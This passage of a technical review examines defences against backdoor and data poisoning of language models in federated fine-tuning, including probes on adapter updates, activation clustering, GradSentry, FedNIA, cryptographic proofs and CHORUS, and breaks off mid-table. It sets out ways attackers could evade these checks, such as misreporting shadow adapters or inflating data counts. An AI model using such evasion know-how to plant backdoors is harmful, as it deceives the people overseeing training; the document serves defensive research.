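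The server should make these honest examples itself, even though it would be less work to use the updates that clients send and assume that most are honest. To test an attacker who can add to the stored prompts, Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 benign prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. The new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. If three of a federation's ten clients were malicious, a reference set built from client updates would contain a far larger share of poison.

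## Does a probe hold against an attacker who expects it?

The error rates for Safe-FedLLM all come from tests against attackers who did not try to avoid the probe. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to evade it, might get far more poisoned updates past it. The main argument that a defence will still hold is that an update has to be unusual to do harm, so an attacker cannot both do harm and stay hidden.

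### Why a harmful update should be visible

Li and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on honest updates, make this argument for linear regression. Suppose that each attacker adds a change $\psi$ to an otherwise honest update, and that attackers hold a share $f_a$ of the total weight in the average. After the next step of local training, client $k$'s weights differ from what they would have been without the attack by an average of

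$$f_a\Big(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_{i=1}^{B} \langle \psi, x_{k,i}\rangle\, x_{k,i}\Big]\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the $x_{k,i}$ are the client's $B$ training examples. Li and colleagues omit the proof, but the two terms are easy to interpret. Averaging moves the shared model by $f_a\psi$. The client then trains on its own data, which partly corrects the errors that this shift causes, and the second term is the correction.

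For a model with a single weight, let the attackers' share $f_a$ be 0.3, the change they send $\psi$ be 1, and $\eta\sum x^2$ be 0.4. The attack moves the weight by 0.3 and training then reverses 0.12 of that, leaving a deviation of 0.18. Halving either the change or the attackers' share halves the deviation. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers must either send small changes, which do little damage, or large ones, which the server can detect.

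This argument is good when the attacker wants to damage a simple model's general accuracy, but it is much weaker for backdoors and probes.

### Where the argument weakens

The server cannot observe $\psi$ because it doesn't know what update the client would have sent honestly. If an attacker reverses the sign of an honest update, $\psi$ is twice as long as that update, but the update the server receives has a normal length. Li and colleagues note that limits on length miss this attack. If honest clients differ widely, a fairly large $\psi$ may also look like ordinary variation.

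The argument also measures harm by the size of the weight change, but a backdoor only has to change the model's response to inputs that contain the trigger. When Lelle added five poisoned examples to 546 clean ones on Qwen 2.5 7B, the backdoor already worked 58% of the time. On this model, none of his weight statistics reliably separated poisoned adapters from clean ones.

Small changes can also build up over many rounds. The correction term depends on honest training examples that overlap with $\psi$, so it can be close to zero if no honest client's data contain anything like the trigger. Without any correction, if $f_a = 0.3$ and the attacker's change is 0.1 per round, the shared model moves by 0.03 each round, or 3 after 100 rounds. If honest training removed 40% of the deviation every round, the deviation would never exceed 0.075.

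Li and colleagues expect averaging to make small changes negligible. Averaging does cancel changes that point in unrelated directions, but it preserves a change that many clients share. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, measure this with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{bd}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}} - \Delta_{\text{bd}} \rVert^2}$$

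Here $\Delta_{\text{global}}$ is the combined update and $\Delta_{\text{bd}}$ is its component along the backdoor direction. That direction is estimated from the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients. This requires knowing which clients are affected, so the ratio is useful for analysis but not for detection.

Suppose ten updates each have a part of length 0.1 in the backdoor direction and an unrelated part of length 1. The ratio of the squared lengths is 0.01 for each update. Averaging the updates leaves the backdoor part at 0.1 but shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.32, so the ratio rises to about 0.1. The gain would be smaller in practice because real clients share much of their ordinary task.

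In their experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. They attribute the decline to the poisoned examples, which produce little error and hardly affect the update once the model has learned the backdoor. A server that starts checking late may therefore find nothing suspicious in the updates even though the backdoor is already in the model.

An update that a distance measure would flag can still get a low score from a probe. LoRA-Probe's score depends on a single direction in a small part of the adapter. The trade-off between damage and visibility applies only if the harm requires whatever the probe has learned to detect. If LoRA-Probe detects the effect of learning to answer dangerous requests, an attacker can't avoid detection without losing the attack. If it detects the topics or writing style of BeaverTails, an attacker may be able to avoid it without weakening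 the attack. The published results don't show which of these it detects.

### What researchers have tested

Li and colleagues did not test evasion. They consider it inapplicable because their threshold is the round's mean error, which nobody knows until all the updates have arrived. But an attacker doesn't need the exact threshold. With 100 clients per round, the mean should vary only about a tenth as much as a single client's error, if the errors are independent. An update with a clearly lower error than most honest updates would pass in almost any round.

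Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got perfect results on backdoored adapters, but they also assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the detector. They expect that hiding from the detector would weaken the backdoor, but they did not measure by how much, and they call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem.

Tao and colleagues report no experiment in which an attacker optimises against the probe. They list the shared random seed, poor transfer between base models, and drift as limitations, but don't mention an adaptive attacker. They cite research on circumventing older defences as a reason for developing a new one, so not trying anything similar against their own is a serious omission.

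Sun and colleagues tested evasion by altering backdoored adapters for classifying film reviews and checking whether PEFTGuard, their neural network for detecting such adapters, still flagged them. Random noise never got an adapter past PEFTGuard, even when it was strong enough to damage the adapter's ordinary accuracy. Four gradient-based attacks got between 14% and 100% of the adapters through, depending on the attack and its strength.

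Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion greatly degrades the adapter, but their figures only partly support this. In one setting where every adapter evaded the classifier, accuracy on ordinary reviews was 96.9%, compared with 97.1% before the alteration. The backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%, but the standard deviation was 48.1 percentage points, close to the maximum of 49.8 possible with that average. If this is the spread across adapters, as it appears to be, most of the backdoors worked either nearly always or hardly ever, and close to half of the adapters passed the classifier with a working backdoor.

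These attackers had a major advantage, since they could train their own copy of the classifier with the same data and settings. An attacker in a federation might be able to do something similar, because Tao and colleagues have released their code, the main datasets they used are public, and every client receives the same starting adapter that the simulation uses. But a federated attacker controls only part of each round's average, so we can't tell from the results for finished adapters how much damage would reach the shared model.

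### Evidence that the client produces

An attacker may also be able to control what the probe examines. In Shadow-Level, the most accurate variant of Safe-FedLLM, the probe scores a second adapter that Tao and colleagues describe as "client-maintained" and that never enters the shared model. An attacker can make this shadow adapter look completely benign without making the real update any less harmful, which avoids the trade-off between damage and visibility. Shadow-Level's near-perfect error rates therefore apply only to clients that train the shadow adapter as instructed.

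Step-Level has a milder form of this problem. If the client reports its ten local steps, the server can check only the last one against the update the client submits. The other nine provide most of the evidence for the security factor, but the server cannot confirm that they happened.

Client-Level is the most trustworthy variant against an attacker who lies because it scores part of the update that the server will use. The variant that did best against attackers who follow the protocol may be the weakest against one who lies. The experiments cannot test this because every simulated client follows the protocol.

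A server that uses Shadow-Level could check whether the shadow update is similar to the real one. If both adapters start from the same values in the first round, training them on the same data should change them in similar ways. The comparison would become harder as the shared adapter changed, and nobody seems to have tested this check. It would be safer to use the shadow adapter only as additional evidence, so that a good shadow score could never cancel a bad score for the real update.

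The server also doesn't verify how much data a client reports, which affects the client's share of the average. If an honest client has a factor of 0.87 and a malicious one has a factor of 0.13, the malicious client can gain equal influence by claiming 6.7 times as much data. All clients in the experiments held 500 examples, so this problem could not arise. A server could prevent it by capping the reported number or ignoring it.

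### Poison spread across honest clients

Poisoned data can come from honest clients as well as malicious ones, because an organisation can collect poisoned examples without knowing it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of companies that train on user conversations or crowd-sourced data, which anyone can contribute to. Every client then follows the protocol, so there is no malicious client to detect.

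The simulation used 10 clients, two question-answering datasets and two 7B models, Vicuna and Llama-2. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare token. When 10% of the training data were poisoned and spread across the clients, the backdoor worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time and had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

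Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, FreqFed (which looks for frequency patterns in the updates) and FoundationFL (which adds synthetic updates before applying robust aggregation) against distributed poison. When fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero, but FoundationFL did not. All three failed once most clients were affected. These results don't fully support the original abstract's claim that defences designed for malicious clients are "fundamentally ineffective" against distributed poison, or Lelle's use of the research as evidence that such defences fail to catch it.

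This is roughly what the honest-majority assumption predicts, although the IID data in these experiments may also have helped Krum.

The experiments did not include a trained probe. A probe doesn't need a majority of clean clients, so it might still work when most clients are affected. But the poison would be much more diluted than in Safe-FedLLM's tests, where malicious clients trained on harmful answers.

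Diluting the poison lowers an update's score because logistic regression adds up the evidence before converting it to a score. For example, if this sum is −2 for a clean update and 3 for a fully poisoned one, the scores are 0.12 and 0.95. If poison contributes a tenth of an update, the sum is about −1.5 and the score is 0.18, ignoring the rescaling to unit length. Poison would have to contribute about two thirds of the update for the score to reach the threshold of 0.8. A server could train the probe on diluted examples, but the difference it had to detect might then be smaller than the ordinary differences between honest clients.

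Even a probe that detected diluted poison would leave the server with a difficult choice. If all clients have similar amounts of poison, their security factors are similar too, so the server either averages their updates as if there were no defence or skips the round. If it skips every round, the model never learns. Excluding the affected clients would also waste their clean data, as *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out. For this kind of poison, removing individual training examples makes more sense than judging whole clients.

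### How a server could respond

The server could keep the probe secret by training several on private data and choosing one at random in each round. If the chosen probe flags an evasive update 20% of the time, a malicious client that takes part in six rounds has a 26% chance of avoiding every flag. However, an honest client had a 37% chance of at least one false flag in the earlier example, so one flag would still be weak evidence. It is also unclear how much secrecy helps, because Sun and colleagues tested their gradient-based attacks only with an attacker who could copy the classifier's training.

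The server could also generate evasive updates itself, label them as poisoned and retrain the probe. Adding more kinds of trigger to the training data made PEFTGuard much better at detecting unfamiliar ones, so training on evasive updates may help too. But Sun and colleagues did not retrain PEFTGuard on the altered adapters that got past it, and an attacker could adapt again to the retrained probe. Retraining a small probe such as LoRA-Probe would take little compute.

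Limiting the length of updates, which a direction-only probe needs anyway, would help even if the attacker knows about the limit. If no update can be longer than 1 and attackers hold 30% of the weight, their updates can move the shared model by at most 0.3 in one round. They could still move it by up to 30 over 100 rounds if every update passed the probe and pointed the same way, so the limit slows an attack but doesn't rule it out. The limit should cover the whole adapter, including the layers the probe doesn't read.

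Some poison may still get through, so the server could also try to repair the finished model. Sun and colleagues tested fine-mixing, which combines the backdoored model's weights with the original model's and then trains the result on clean examples. It reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. This required 2,500 clean examples for each of the two classes, and they tried it on one film-review task, so it may not work as well against harmful-answer training.

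The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the Safe-FedLLM tests with malicious clients that know the probe and may misreport anything the server can't verify. It should measure the final model's safety as well as the detection rate, because the defence still works if attackers can avoid the probe only by making their updates harmless.

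## Can single training examples and activations be screened the same way?

Several methods find poisoned examples in an honest client's data for removal. They score each training example by the activations it produces in the model or the gradient it would contribute to training. Another method scores a client's whole model in a similar way and needs no data from the client.

### Looking for a separate group

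Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored classifier gives poisoned and ordinary examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its design, but it labels a stop sign "speed limit" because of the attacker's sticker. This difference should show in the activations of the last hidden layer. Their method has four steps:

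1. Train the model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer's activations.
3. For each label separately, compress these activations to ten numbers per example.
4. Split the examples with that label into two groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.

Clustering always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. In one class of handwritten digits, the new model classified 90% of the poisoned group as the digit the attacker had started from, and only 1% as the digit given by their label in the training data.

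Two tests that need less computation compare the sizes of the groups or measure how well two groups fit the data, but both can fail to distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. A poisoned class of warning signs split 29% to 71%, while a clean class of digits split 30% to 70%. The measure of fit was 0.09 for the warning signs with or without poison.

When 10% of the digit data were poisoned, clustering the activations put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews.

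### Projecting onto one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by projection instead. Let $h_i$ be the activations for example $i$, $\bar h$ the average for all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those activations vary most. The score is

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The number removed per label is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. DnC, one of the outlier filters in the Safe-FedLLM comparison, uses much the same calculation on client updates.

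Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 settings in their main results. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate after retraining still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

The method doesn't test whether a class contains poison. If the defender expects up to 250 poisoned images and doesn't know which class they are in, the rule removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

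Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which a threshold on this projection separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned activations, $\sigma^2$ is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of examples that are poisoned. The averages must be farther apart when poisoned examples are rarer. If $\sigma$ is 1, they must be about 7.7 apart when 10% of examples are poisoned, and about 24.5 apart when 1% are.

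The method can fail the same way DnC did in the example of five updates. If those pairs of numbers are activations for five training examples with the same label, the poisoned example scores about 1.5, while the honest ones score between 4.8 and 61.

A defender with labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers could get the direction from those instead of from the suspect data. They would take the difference between the two groups' average activations and project the activations of new training examples onto it. This is the closest equivalent of a trained probe for single examples and, like a trained probe, it depends on labelled poison.

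### Does poison have to stand apart?

Both 2018 methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no detector can work without some such assumption. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Someone could have collected much the same dataset honestly by photographing many cats in hats, so the data alone can't show that the hat is an attack.

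Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. If a legitimate feature is stronger than the trigger, the method removes the wrong examples, although they point out that an attacker could then exploit that feature even more effectively. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset to illustrate it.

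Several studies have also found that the separation can be weak in practice. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the defender knew which class to search. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering's measure of fit could not distinguish clean image sets from sets that also contained triggers for naturally occurring backdoors.

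Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, add that the separation varies between datasets and that an adaptive attacker can suppress it. They force a difference to appear by training a model on the suspect data together with a small set of clean examples that have random labels and much more weight. The random labels prevent the model from learning the normal link between images and labels, but the clean examples contain no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's label survives. Any example that the model still classifies as labelled is therefore suspicious. On CIFAR-10, this method needs 250 to 2,000 examples that the defender knows to be clean.

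Most of these methods process one class at a time, which suits classifiers. But conversations have no class labels, so a defender who fine-tunes a chatbot would need another way to group them, or a score that doesn't depend on groups. Researchers were still tuning spectral signatures for models of program code in 2025 (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*).

### One gradient per example

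Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately. They come from the same group that studied poison spread across honest clients. Their method uses the gradient at the output projection, the last matrix in a language model, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one training example, that gradient is

$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top$$

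Here $h_t$ is the internal state at position $t$, $p_t$ is the model's predicted probability for each token, and $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. GradSentry works as follows:

1. Compute $G$ for the example without changing the model.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and of the columns. For Llama-2-7B, this reduces a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 to one of 4,000 by 512.
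3. Find the 16 largest singular values.
4. Calculate their spectral entropy, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did for finished adapters, and divide it by $\ln 16$ to get a score $\bar H$ between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat this for every example, estimate the distribution of the scores, and put the cut-off at the lowest point between its two peaks. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
6. Remove every example above the cut-off, then fine-tune on the rest.

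The score is 1 if all 16 singular values are equal and close to 0 if one of them dominates.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets with 10% of examples poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The table gives the range across these four attacks. The last column comes from a separate test with no poison.

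| Dataset | Poisoned examples caught | F1 score | Clean examples removed when none are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 0.70 to 0.73 | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 100% | 0.996 to 0.997 | 0.06% |
| NQ | 100% | 0.974 to 0.977 | 0.58% |

Filtering reduced the backdoors' success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%, which clustering methods could not do. On six other language models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, poisoned examples again had higher entropy, but the best cut-off ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. The fallback of 0.7 could therefore remove many clean examples on some models.

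The result depends heavily on the choice of matrix. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for other parts of Llama-2-7B, including the first-layer LoRA $B$ matrices, which LoRA-Probe uses. Even with the best possible cut-off, the F1 score there was only 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.18 for flagging every example. This adds to the evidence from backdoored adapters that favours later layers, although LoRA-Probe uses the direction of a whole update rather than the entropy of one gradient.

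### Higher entropy in one example, lower in an adapter

GradSentry's result seems to contradict the concentration argument that a backdoor should lower the entropy of an adapter's weight change. Lelle found lower entropy in the MLP matrices of poisoned adapters on Qwen 1.5B, but the evidence from other models is mixed.

Zhao and colleagues say the entropy is higher because a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger. The length of the answer may be a simpler explanation. In their formula for $G$, each token that counts towards the loss adds one term to the sum, and each term adds at most one nonzero singular value. If only the answer counts, a three-token answer gives at most three nonzero singular values, so $\bar H$ can't exceed $\ln 3/\ln 16$, about 0.40. All four attacks end the answer with the same text, which tells the user to click a link for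 more information. If that text has 12 tokens, adding it to the three-token answer raises the limit to $\ln 15/\ln 16$, about 0.98.

Length would also explain how both findings could be true. Suppose each clean answer contributes three directions of strength 1 that no other example shares, and each poisoned example adds the same 12 directions for the attacker's text. The table gives the entropy before rescaling for one example and for the sum of 1,000 examples.

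| | No poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| Sum of 1,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned in the second column | 8.01 | 7.54 |

The attacker's text spreads each poisoned example's gradient over more directions. But the added directions are the same in all 50 poisoned examples, so they reach a strength of 50 when the gradients are summed, while every other direction stays at 1. The poisoned sum is therefore more concentrated than the clean one.

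The difference between one gradient and an accumulated update is enough, in principle, to resolve the contradiction. It may not be the whole explanation, because the adapter studies used attention and MLP matrices rather than the output projection. Calculating both entropies from the same poisoned dataset could test this.

A more urgent test is to give clean examples a harmless ending of the same length, such as advice to consult a glossary. If GradSentry flags those too, it detects long answers rather than backdoors. It would probably miss a backdoor like Lelle's, which only changes one label to another. It would also detect training on harmful answers poorly, since both honest and harmful answers in chatbot data are often long enough to fill all 16 singular values.

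Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows the method. The attacker adds ordinary sentences to the prompt and more of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. However, the malicious text never changed, so the test didn't cover shortening it, which would be the easiest evasion if detection depends on its length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who directly minimises the entropy might do better.

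### Testing a client's model with noise

A federated server can't use any of these methods on its clients' data. It could run public data through each client's model instead, as Raza and colleagues' auditor does, but it may not have suitable public data. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, replace the data with random noise. In each round, the server:

1. generates 100 random inputs of the same size as real ones;
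2. runs them through the current shared model and every client's model, and averages each model's activations in every layer;
3. trains an autoencoder to rebuild the shared model's activations;
4. runs each client's activations through the autoencoder and records the reconstruction error $e_k$;
5. drops every client whose error exceeds the mean by more than two standard deviations, and averages the rest.

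To justify this, Hallaji and colleagues approximate the change in average activations, $\phi$, that a client's update causes:

$$\phi(w + \Delta_k) - \phi(w) \approx J\,\Delta_k$$

The matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the activations are to each weight, so the comparison emphasizes weight changes that affect the model's activations on noise. An honest client with unusual data may also cause such changes. A backdoor may cause very few, because random noise is unlikely to contain the trigger.

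The tests used three datasets of small images and 50 clients with non-IID data. Between 2% and 20% of the clients were malicious, and they corrupted images, changed labels or planted backdoors with a small visible patch. For every kind of attack, FedNIA ranked first among the aggregation methods tested, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable as the number of attackers grew. Its lead over RFA, a median-based rule, wasn't statistically significant on backdoors, and neither was its lead over FLAME on changed labels.

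The cut-off seriously limits how many clients FedNIA can drop. Under Cantelli's inequality, which Hallaji and colleagues cite, at most $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of a set of values can lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 20% when $\lambda = 2$. FedNIA drops only clients strictly above the cut-off, so it always drops fewer than 20% of them. In the hardest test, 10 of the 50 clients were malicious, so at least one poisoned update must have entered the average in every round.

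The problem is worse in small rounds. Suppose three clients have errors of 1, 1 and 100. The mean is 34 and the standard deviation is 46.7, so the cut-off is about 127 and the server accepts all three. No set of three errors can put a client above the cut-off, so FedNIA with this setting would reject no one in a federation like Tao and colleagues', which selects three clients per round. A lower $\lambda$ would help, but in Hallaji and colleagues' tests, reducing it from 2 to 1 made the server reject many more honest clients. The server could instead fix the cut-off in advance, as Raza and colleagues do.

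Hallaji and colleagues also describe a test with adaptive attackers, but those attackers knew nothing about the server's defence. The researchers expect the method to extend to transformer models, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

### Who can use which method

| Method | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Training examples with class labels, and a model trained on them | A central trainer, or a client on its own data |
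| GradSentry | Training examples and the model before fine-tuning | A central trainer, or a client on its own data |
| FedNIA | Each client's model | A federated server |
| Probe on updates | Each client's update and labelled examples of updates | A federated server |

A company that fine-tunes a model on centrally gathered data can screen every example, so it has little reason to judge only whole updates. In a federation, only the clients can screen individual examples. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a data-centre graphics card, so a client with such a card would need 10 to 25 seconds to screen 500 examples, and would have to do it only once.

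Honest organisations that have collected poisoned examples by accident have good reason to screen their data. A malicious client will skip the screening or report that it found nothing, and the server can't detect either without seeing the data. So even if every honest client screens its own examples, the server still needs a defence that works on updates or models.

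## What can be checked when the updates are hidden or look normal?

A probe has to read each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Even when the server can read the updates, they may look normal. Several other checks use cryptographic proofs about an update, the behaviour of the updated model, or a record of the training, without reading the weights directly. Most of these checks detect different attacks from those a probe detects.

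### What secure aggregation leaves to inspect

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take the three updates from the first example, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9. Suppose the first two clients share the number 5, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 7. They send:

- $0.2 + 5 + 3 = 8.2$
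- $0.1 - 5 + 7 = 2.1$
- $-0.9 - 3 - 7 = -10.9$

The server adds these up and gets −0.6, the correct sum, but it can't identify which client lowered it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this protects confidentiality but doesn't stop a client from submitting a harmful update.

The sum of the updates carries some information about the data. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a dishonest server could learn enough from summed gradients to build a backdoor. An honest server could in principle score the sum with a linear probe. If the probe doesn't divide updates by their length, the sum's score equals the clients' scores added together (before the conversion to a value between 0 and 1). Three honest clients that each score −2 would give −6, while two honest clients and a poisoned one that scores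 3 would give −1. The server could skip the round, though it wouldn't know which client sent the poisoned update.

This would work only in small rounds. If 100 clients' scores each vary by about 1, their sum varies by about 10, which hides the shift of 5 from one poisoned client. LoRA-Probe would also need retraining, because it divides each update by its own length, which the server can't do when it has only their sum.

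### Proving something about a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove a statement about its update without revealing the update. The client also has to show that the update in the proof is the one added to the sum.

*Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol, describes how to prove that an update $x$ is no longer than a limit $B$. The client converts its update to whole numbers and finds four more whole numbers such that

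$$\lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = B^2$$

Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so a client whose update is short enough can always write the missing amount, $B^2$ minus the update's squared length, as such a sum. For example, if $x = (2, 3)$ and $B = 5$, the squared length is 13 and the missing amount is $25 - 13 = 12 = 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$. If the update is too long, the missing amount is negative and cannot be a sum of squares.

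The cryptography works with remainders, so an update that is too long can still pass the length check. For example, if all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101, the update $(11, 2, 1)$ has a squared length of 126, which counts as 25 and passes. The client therefore also has to prove that no entry is large enough to cause this. In practice the divisor is very large, and an approximate proof of the entries' size is enough.

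This proof is useful because a direction-only probe needs a length limit anyway. But a poisoned update of normal length passes it.

*zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) uses rank-based statistics such as the median to set limits for individual updates. Finding the median requires sorting the clients' values, which takes too much computation when the values are hidden and there are many clients. *zPROBE* therefore divides the clients into random clusters and computes the statistics from each cluster's combined update. Zero-knowledge proofs then identify updates outside the limits, and the server removes them. The computation required grows more slowly than the number of clients. The tests covered image recognition.

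If 30% of clients are malicious and each cluster has three members, only about a third of the clusters ($0.7^3$) contain no malicious client, so a median across clusters may be poisoned. Smaller clusters would help but would reveal more about each member. The limits also can't exclude a poisoned update whose values are all ordinary.

A proof can also cover the training, for instance by showing that the client carried out a training step correctly. This would stop a client from tampering with its weights, but not from training correctly on harmful answers, because the proof doesn't check the content of the training data.

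### Could a client prove its probe score?

None of these schemes proves a probe's score, but the calculation looks simple enough. LoRA-Probe flags an update if its score is at least 0.8, which means that $a \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert + c$ is at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Let $k = 1.39 - c$ and suppose that $k$ is positive. An update passes if $a \cdot x$ is negative or if

$$(a \cdot x)^2 < k^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$$

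This form needs no division, square root or exponential. In the earlier example with $a = (-2, 5)$ and $c = -1$, the update $(3, 4)$ gives 196 on the left and about 142 on the right, so it correctly fails the check.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) already gives proofs for calculations similar to a probe's. Its aggregator compares updates by cosine similarity, drops those that fail a threshold, and takes a weighted average of the rest. It then proves to outsiders that it did all three steps correctly, without revealing the updates or how many it rejected. The calculations are similar because a probe's score is also a cosine multiplied by a constant, plus an offset.

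The overhead of such schemes may be manageable for LoRA-Probe, because adapters are much smaller than full language models and the probe probably reads only about 41,000 numbers. Model size is a common objection to these schemes, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* describes stronger cryptographic protocols as resource-intensive for federated models with billions of parameters.

A harder problem is that a client needs the probe's weights $a$ to write its own proof, so a malicious client could adjust its update until it just passed. If the aggregator writes the proof instead, it can keep the weights secret, but it must compute the score, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. The proof above also gives only a pass or a fail, so the server could use it to exclude clients but not to assign them security factors.

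### Testing how a neighbour's adapter behaves

Some federations have no server. Each participant, or node, trains an adapter, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. This spreads a backdoor from node to node. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called CHORUS, which evaluates each adapter by how the model responds to test prompts. The backdoor in their experiments makes the model refuse any request that contains the word "BadMagic".

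#### Copying a refusal

The first test exploits an odd property of such backdoors. A model with a refusal backdoor is unusually ready to copy a refusal it sees in the prompt, even when the trigger word is a different one. The node proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random word, such as "Placid".
2. Write 30 test prompts. Each has two ordinary questions with answers, a third question that contains "Placid" and gets a refusal, and a new question that also contains "Placid".
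3. Count how often the neighbour's adapter refuses the new question.
4. Share the result with the adapter's other receivers. If most of them count more than 25% refusals, they all reject the adapter.

The node doesn't need to know the real trigger. In one comparison on non-IID data, the attacker's adapter refused 43% to 53% of the time with five different trigger words, while honest adapters refused 10% to 20% of the time.

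#### Looking for a memorised refusal

The second test searches for the attacker's exact wording. The node repeats the prompts with a helpful answer in place of the refusal and collects phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's output. The receivers pool these phrases. For each phrase $y$, the node then measures how much more likely an adapter $\theta$ is to produce $y$ after seeing it in the prompt:

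$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the logarithm of the probability, divided by the number of tokens in the phrase. An adapter that has memorised the phrase hardly changes, because it already gives the phrase a high probability. The node first discards common phrases such as "Here is a", which every adapter has memorised. It then divides the neighbour's $\Delta$ by that of its own adapter and rejects the neighbour if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the attacker's adapter had a $\Delta$ of −0.08 and the node's own had 1.07, a ratio of −0.07.

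In runs with one to three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and honest participants' ratios were at least 0.110. The limit of 0.1 separates the two groups, but it is very close to the lowest honest participant's ratio, and Biswas and colleagues chose it after seeing these ratios.

The first test alone caught 90.3% of the poisoned adapters and the second alone caught 91.8%, but together they caught them all. The first test weakens as training continues, with the attacker's average refusal rate falling from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The second needs several rounds to collect phrases.

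#### Results, and a comparison with AlignIns

The main experiments had 16 nodes with three neighbours each, one of them malicious, and non-IID data. Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which filters updates by direction. AlignIns measures how closely each update's direction matches that of a reference update, and how often the signs of its largest entries match the signs in most other updates. It drops any update more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure.

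The table gives the backdoor's success rate among the attacker's three neighbours, along with the shares of poisoned adapters caught and honest adapters rejected.

| Model and dataset | Success, no defence | Success, AlignIns | Success, CHORUS | AlignIns: caught / honest rejected | CHORUS: caught / honest rejected |
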